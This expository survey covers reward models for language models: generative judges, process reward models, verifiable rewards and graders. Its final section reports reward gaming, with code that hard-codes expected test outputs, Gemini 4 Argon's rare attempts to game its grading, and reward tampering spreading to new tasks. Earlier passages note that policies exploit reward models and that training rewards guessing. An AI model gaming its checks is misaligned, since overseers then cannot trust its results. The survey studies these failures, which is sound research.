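Switching to the model's own critiques was essential. When the team trained the 8B scoring layer on critiques borrowed from Llama 405B, accuracy fell by 5.60 points and the best-of-16 win rate by 3.31, which more than cancelled the gains from having critiques. Accuracy and win rate fell because the scoring layer was trained on Llama 405B's critiques but used with those of a weaker model.

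*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge, built on Llama 3.1 8B, that reads two answers, reasons about them and names the better one. The judge has no scoring layer, and its training used no outside critiques. The model wrote several judgments for each training pair, and the team then used DPO to train it to favor judgments that named the right winner over those that named the wrong one.

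In one test, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge repeatedly praised the longer list for its detail and chose it. The trained judge also said the short answer lacked depth, but chose it because the user had asked for two.

On held-out pairs from its training dataset, the trained judge chose correctly 73.9% of the time, about the same as a Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench, where the data was unfamiliar, it scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for a version trained to name the winner without reasoning. When the team trained on mathematics, code and logic instead, the scalar models scored about 94% on pairs like those in training, and the judge scored 90.2%. But on RewardBench's Reasoning section, the judge scored 87.2%, while the Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing.

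Mahan and colleagues also tried training the judge on explanations from a model that had already seen which answer was right. This judge did well on pairs like those in its training data but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect the cause was a mismatch between the text the judge was trained on and the text it writes itself, which Ankner and colleagues had also tried to avoid.

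A judge that only compares answers doesn't directly give the score that PPO needs. Mahan and colleagues derive one by comparing each new answer with a fixed reference answer. If p is the probability that the new answer wins, Bradley-Terry implies

r(new) − r(reference) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

so an 80% chance of winning becomes a reward of 1.39, and a 50% chance becomes zero. They did not train a policy this way, and they left reward hacking for later work.

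### Judges trained with few human labels

These methods still need labels showing which answer is better. *Prometheus 2*, by Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), used GPT-4 to produce them. It is an open model that can grade one answer from 1 to 5 or choose between two, based on a criterion the user supplies. Its training data covers 1,000 such criteria and includes GPT-4's written feedback on each answer or pair.

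Training one model to both grade and compare responses gave disappointing results, so Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and merged their weights, much as WARM averages reward models. The larger merged model averaged 79.2% on three sets of human comparisons, compared with 75.3% for joint training. Merging two graders or two comparers did not help, which suggests that the benefit came from combining the two skills. The merged model's grades correlated at 0.56 with human grades, compared with 0.45 for the first Prometheus and 0.68 for GPT-4. The researchers caution that the model handles only the two formats it trained on, whereas a proprietary model can follow almost any grading instructions.

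Meta's *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) went further and used no human preference labels. The team had a model answer a user's request, then write a similar but different request and answer that one. The second answer may be well written, but it doesn't address the original request, so the team could label it as worse. A Llama 3 70B judge then wrote up to 15 judgments of each pair, and the team kept one that ranked the first answer higher. They trained the judge on these judgments and repeated the process.

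The model's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 83.9 after one round and reached 88.3 after five. Taking a majority vote of 32 judgments raised it to 88.7, about level with the 88.8 of a scalar model trained from the same starting model on human HelpSteer2 ratings. The largest gain was on Chat Hard, which rose from 58.9 to 84.2. That section includes polished answers to a slightly different question, as do the synthetic pairs. The Reasoning score ended at 81.0, lower than after the first round. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better answer, agreement rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The method clearly improved the model's judging, but probably by less than the RewardBench scores suggest.

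Another line of work at Meta used one model as both policy and judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the improved model produced the data for the next round. Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%.

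The model's judging improved less. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the team added the grading examples, which they had filtered using human rankings. Self-training then raised it only to 81.7%. Average answer length more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which may explain some of the wins. The model gained little in mathematics and reasoning. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually.

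*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to keep the judge improving by training it on a model's comparisons of its own grades. The same model, Llama 3 8B, answered prompts, graded its answers, and then compared pairs of those grades to decide which was more accurate. The team also chose shorter answers when scores were close. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% when the judge received no training.

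The team trained the judge for only two of the four rounds because its biases grew. After one round, the model preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. Agreement with human rankings improved at first and then slipped.

### How far to trust a judge

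A judge that compares two answers should choose the same one whichever comes first. In Meta's tests on HelpSteer2, its Self-Taught Evaluator was right 71.0% of the time on average, but right in both orders only 60.6% of the time. Training had raised both figures by a few points without narrowing the gap. The model in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* grew more biased towards whichever judgment came first, despite a correction meant to offset this. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts helps, but doubles the computation.

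The wording of the instructions can matter even more. Yuan and colleagues asked their model to award points one at a time for relevance, coverage and other criteria. Agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6% with another prompt that also used a five-point scale but described the grades as quality levels to choose from.

Language models may also favour their own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger this preference was. Self-rewarding training is particularly vulnerable to this bias because the judge sees only its own answers. The Meta-Rewarding judge improved little at evaluating answers by other models.

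JudgeBench, released in October 2024, tests judges on difficult questions where one answer is objectively correct. Strong general models such as GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Writing out a judgment can't help much when the judge can't solve the problem. Scalar models struggled too. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that the retrained Skywork 27B model scored 94.3 on RewardBench but only 66.5 on JudgeBench.

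### Helping human reviewers and grading by rules

In June 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques pointing out errors in code, to help human reviewers, who accept convincing mistakes when they judge answers in a hurry. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had just found it, which gave the trainers known errors to check critiques against. On code with naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

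CriticGPT also invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Unlike a score, a written critique lets a reviewer look at the line in question and see whether the bug exists.

In July 2024 OpenAI described Rule-Based Rewards, which break a safety judgment into simple statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a reply. The system then adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the score of a reward model trained for helpfulness:

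total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the probability that a statement is true and w is its weight. OpenAI fitted the weights so that a polite refusal of a dangerous request would outrank both a lecture and a harmful answer. Changing the safety policy requires rewriting some statements and refitting the weights, but not collecting new human preferences.

OpenAI measured the result with an F1 score, which combined how often the model avoided unsafe replies with how often it avoided refusing harmless requests. The model trained with the rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the one trained on human safety preferences, which was very safe but refused too many harmless requests. Rules suit safety because a developer can state most of the desired behaviour in advance, whereas it is harder to list what makes an essay good.

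### Whether judges overtook scalar models

Generative judges improved quickly in 2024 but did not take the lead on RewardBench. By October, a 70B judge from Salesforce had scored 92.7, while NVIDIA's scalar model of the same size had scored 94.1. Scalar models kept improving too, and in 2025 an 8B scalar model from Skywork scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2.

Researchers meanwhile began training judges by reinforcement learning. RM-R1 (2025) first classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). For reasoning, it solves the problem itself before comparing the two answers. Its reward depends on whether it names the right winner, so, as with GenRM's training checks, a judge can still earn that reward by luck despite poor reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained judges on people's written comments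 as well as their verdicts. These judges outperformed others built from the same base models but trained on verdicts alone.

The same paper found that which type of model does better depends on size. Scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgments of long answers, scalar models took most of the top places, but generative models did better on reasoning.

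Some comparisons overstate the newer judges' advantage because they use old scalar models. *RightDiff* (2026), from November, compares its generative model with ArmoRM and other scalar models of ArmoRM's generation. The only scalar model in the main comparison of *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) is Skywork's 8B model from 2024. On the three benchmarks reported in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, that model averages 76.0 and an 8B model from Skywork's 2025 series averages 83.2, so a new judge could beat the 2024 model by seven points without beating the 2025 one.

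Better ranking also doesn't guarantee a better reward. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative model from the same 3B base on the same preference data. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but it lost this advantage when the probability of its verdict served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to pick the better answer, and its confidence in that choice is a poor measure of how good an answer is. *RRC* instead has the model rank a group of answers and computes rewards from the ranking.

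Rubric rewards, which spread in 2025, extend the idea behind OpenAI's rules to open-ended tasks by giving each prompt its own criteria. Most methods grade each answer separately against these criteria. *MatrixReward* (2026) instead compares answers on each criterion, and policies trained with it averaged 63.0 on four writing and chat benchmarks. That was 6.9 points above DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that used separate grades, but only 1.2 above the strongest other method that compared answers. Most of the gain seems to come from comparing answers.

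Writing out a judgment takes more computation than producing only a score, which remains a reason to keep scalar models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines a quick score with written reasoning in one system, and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to choose which answers to reason about.

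## Rewards for work that can be checked

A judge model that writes out its reasoning takes a lot of compute to run and can still be wrong. For many mathematics and programming problems, a short program can judge the work instead, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. Early in 2024, researchers often used such checks to label training data for reward models. By the end of the year, some were using the results directly as the reward.

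### Scoring each step

An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, so it can't show where the solution went wrong. A process reward model scores each step. OpenAI researchers had trained one on human labels in 2023, but labeling every step of a solution to a competition problem takes skilled people a lot of time.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a way to label the steps of a solution using only the known final answer. A second language model continues the solution from a given step eight times, and a program checks each continuation's final answer. If six of the eight are correct, the step gets a soft label of 6/8, or 0.75. Its hard label is 1, because a hard label is 0 only when all eight fail. The team trained on hard labels, which required no changes to a standard language-model training pipeline.

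Both labels measure whether the second model can still reach the answer, which can differ from whether the step is right. A wrong step counts as good if the model later corrects it, and a correct step counts as bad if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

To test the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, the team sampled 256 solutions per problem and chose the one whose weakest step scored highest. With a 67B DeepSeek model, this solved 47.0% of a sample of competition problems from MATH, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, which has easier grade-school problems, the process reward model beat the outcome model by only 0.7 points. PPO training with a reward for each step raised Mistral-7B from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 31.3%.

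Labelling every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations at eight per step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs continuations from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first error is probably in the second half, and if none does, it is probably in the first. Repeating this on the faulty half finds the first error among 16 steps in four rounds, or 32 continuations.

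The Google DeepMind team also stored the continuations in a tree so that later searches could start from them. They favoured wrong answers that branched off from beginnings that usually led to correct ones, since those contain mistakes the model should have avoided. This produced over 1.5 million step labels without human annotators. The resulting reward model helped raise Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on the MATH sample, and Gemma 2 27B from 42.3% to 58.2%. Both higher scores come from a vote weighted by the reward model's scores, so the gains include whatever voting alone would have added.

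According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic labels can still be less reliable than labels from people or language-model judges. A later method, PRIME, skips the labelling stage by deriving step rewards from outcome labels, and it updates the reward model as the policy changes.

### More computation at answer time

A process reward model can score a half-finished solution, so a system can drop weak attempts early and use its computation on better ones. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on MATH with a PaLM 2 model. They first trained a scorer on OpenAI's human step labels, but even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspect this was because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, which differed from PaLM 2's. Applying Math-Shepherd's method to PaLM 2's own solutions worked better.

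The team compared best-of-N with beam search, which uses the scores while solutions are still being written. With a budget of 16, beam search might write 16 first steps, keep the four that score highest, write four continuations of each, and repeat until the solutions are complete. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N on small budgets. As the budget grew towards 256, its lead shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-N.

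Problem difficulty explains much of this. The team sorted problems into five levels by how often the model solved them unaided. More beam search made results worse on the two easiest levels, but it consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth. Neither method made much progress on the hardest level. The team thinks results fell on easy problems because the scorer is mostly right about them, so searching more mainly amplifies its remaining errors. This is overoptimization, even though the policy is not being trained. Some of the solutions that search produced ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had shrunk to one or two steps. A more powerful search, which looked several steps ahead before scoring each option, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

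Choosing the method by each problem's difficulty worked about as well with 16 samples as best-of-N did with 64. But the comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

They also trained the model to revise its answers in sequence, which worked best on easy problems. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the system still needed a scorer or a vote to choose among the versions. For the same total computation, a small model with extra time to answer could beat one about 14 times larger on problems the small model already sometimes solved, but the larger model was the better use of computation on the hardest problems.

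### Tülu 3 and RLVR

Step scorers still put a learned model between the check and the policy. In November 2024 Ai2 released Tülu 3, a family of open chat models built on Llama 3.1, whose last training stage removed it. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, called this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a checking function v:

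v(x, y) = 10 if the response passes the check, and 0 if it does not

The team chose the value 10 after pilot runs and trained the model with PPO. They gave a penalty of 10 to any response that ran past the length limit without ending.

The data consisted of 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a minimum number of words. For GSM8K, the program compares the last number in the response with the known answer. MATH answers come in more forms, so the program looks for them in three ways. When the team evaluated models this way, scores were sometimes up to 10 points higher than with a single expected format, so a simple check can reject many correct answers.

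The table gives scores for three models before and after RLVR. All three had already gone through DPO. IFEval tests how well models follow instructions with checkable constraints.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
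| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

The gains are mostly small and limited to the skills that the team trained. The largest gain, for the 405B model on MATH, came from a run that used only MATH problems and that the team stopped after 75 steps for lack of compute. Part of that gain made up for an earlier loss, because DPO had lowered the model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9.

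Exact checks did not prevent overoptimization. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K or 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. Weakening the KL penalty let the policy drift further, which usually lowered its average score. The team also wrote a version of IFEval with new constraints, on which the final 8B model scored 24.3, compared with 82.4 on the original. RLVR had added only 0.4 points on the new version. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar gap, so RLVR is not the only cause, but the result suggests that models learn particular constraints more readily than they learn to follow constraints in general.

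Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward. This did worse on GSM8K than the verifiable reward alone and made average scores across all benchmarks noisier. But they got the best results when they used a reward model's weights to initialize PPO's value model, which predicts how much reward a partial response will eventually earn.

The idea behind RLVR is older than the name. Lambert and colleagues describe their method as a simplified form of earlier work such as STaR (2022), which has a model write out its reasoning and then trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer. VinePPO (2024) had already used right-or-wrong rewards on GSM8K and MATH, and other researchers had trained models on the results of running the models' code. Tülu 3 added instruction following and made the method one stage in training a general chat model.

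### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Two months before Tülu 3, OpenAI had shown much larger gains from reinforcement learning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

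OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but did not say what the reward was. Many readers inferred that o1 had learned from problems with checkable answers. The results are consistent with this inference, since people strongly preferred an early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for mathematics, code and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. But a reward model trained to judge reasoning could have produced the same pattern.

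OpenAI said it used a learned scorer at answer time, and that o1 scored 93% on the AIME when the scorer chose among 1,000 samples, compared with 83% for a vote among 64. For problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 tuned for programming could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when a learned scorer and test cases chose the submissions, and 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, so much of the difficulty lay in identifying which of its programs were correct.

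On 20 November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview, which showed users its full reasoning. DeepSeek (2024) claimed results comparable to o1-preview's and reported that AIME scores rose steadily as the model reasoned for longer. *Reasoning Revealed* gives the model's AIME score as 52.5%, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. The release included no model card or training details, according to Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* (2024).

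In December OpenAI previewed reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train its models on their own tasks. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, the customer supplies training data, validation data and a grader. Microsoft said the training requires dozens to thousands of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils reinforcement fine tuning to build specialized AI models* reported that a tuned o1-mini beat the larger o1 at identifying genes in one demonstration.

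The announcement also gave the strongest public hint about how o1 was trained. In the video *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, OpenAI's head of research said that the service used the same reinforcement learning algorithms that had brought the company's own models to expert level. This makes it more likely that o1 was trained partly on graded answers, but it doesn't show who or what graded them. OpenAI's documentation lists graders that match text, run Python code or use a language model to assign a score. Grades run from 0 to 1 and can give partial credit. OpenAI has since begun to retire these graders.

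*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, described a complete training recipe. To make the first model described there, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a base model with no chat training and trained it on the sum of two equally weighted rewards. The first was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against test cases. The second was for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

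DeepSeek replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

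R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew much longer without any reward for length. DeepSeek said it did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because the policy learned to exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining them in response would also have taken more compute and complicated the process.

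R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, and the model did less well at writing and open questions. For R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back reward models for tasks without a checkable answer. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs whose responses were similar in length, and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses. The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but the preference-based rewards applied only in the last 400, because longer training against them risked reward hacking.

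### Guessing, imperfect graders and gaming

The success of R1 led many groups to adopt RLVR, and some of their reported gains may be overstated. Tu, Wu and colleagues point out in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) that papers often give the trained model more attempts per problem than the model it started from. When both get the same number, the gain often shrinks and sometimes disappears. In such cases, training has mostly made the model quicker to find answers it could already reach. Other experiments, with longer training or rewards for unlikely correct answers, produced solutions that sampling from the original model had not. Leaked test problems can also inflate scores, since a model may have memorised the answers.

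Another drawback is that the reward rule encourages guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted, at 34.6% to 27.5%, and its stated confidence better predicted whether it was right. A 32B Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63, but accuracy on the questions both attempted stayed at about 17%. A version trained only to imitate R1's answers left 76, so a model can learn to leave fewer questions unanswered by imitating a reasoning model, without any verifiable reward.

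Extending RLVR to medicine or law usually means replacing the exact check with a language model that grades answers against a rubric. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how accurate this grader has to be. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 8B parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks with different graders, and had three leading models judge the results. As a grader, Gemma 4 26B cost an estimated $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three judges. Models trained with Gemma as the grader averaged within about one point of the best.

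A grader's agreement with the three judges only roughly predicted its value in training. On the medical tasks, GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B policy trained with it scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46. This may be partly because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a grader harms training if it ranks those answers wrongly, but not if it is equally harsh on all of them.

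The tolerance has limits. Training with the weakest grader left the 1.7B model well below its starting score, and an 8B model that graded its own answers also got worse, even though its grades agreed fairly well with the judges'. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma as the best compromise after seeing the training results. They never trained a policy with the three expensive judges, so a better grader might still have helped. The method also needs tasks that have a right answer. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide advises customers to check first whether experts working independently reach the same answer.

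Exact checks can be gamed too. A program that hard-codes the expected outputs for a known set of tests earns full reward without solving the problem. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that Gemini 4 Argon had tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Even rare cases matter because, in Anthropic's 2024 experiment on reward tampering, gaming spread to a new task.
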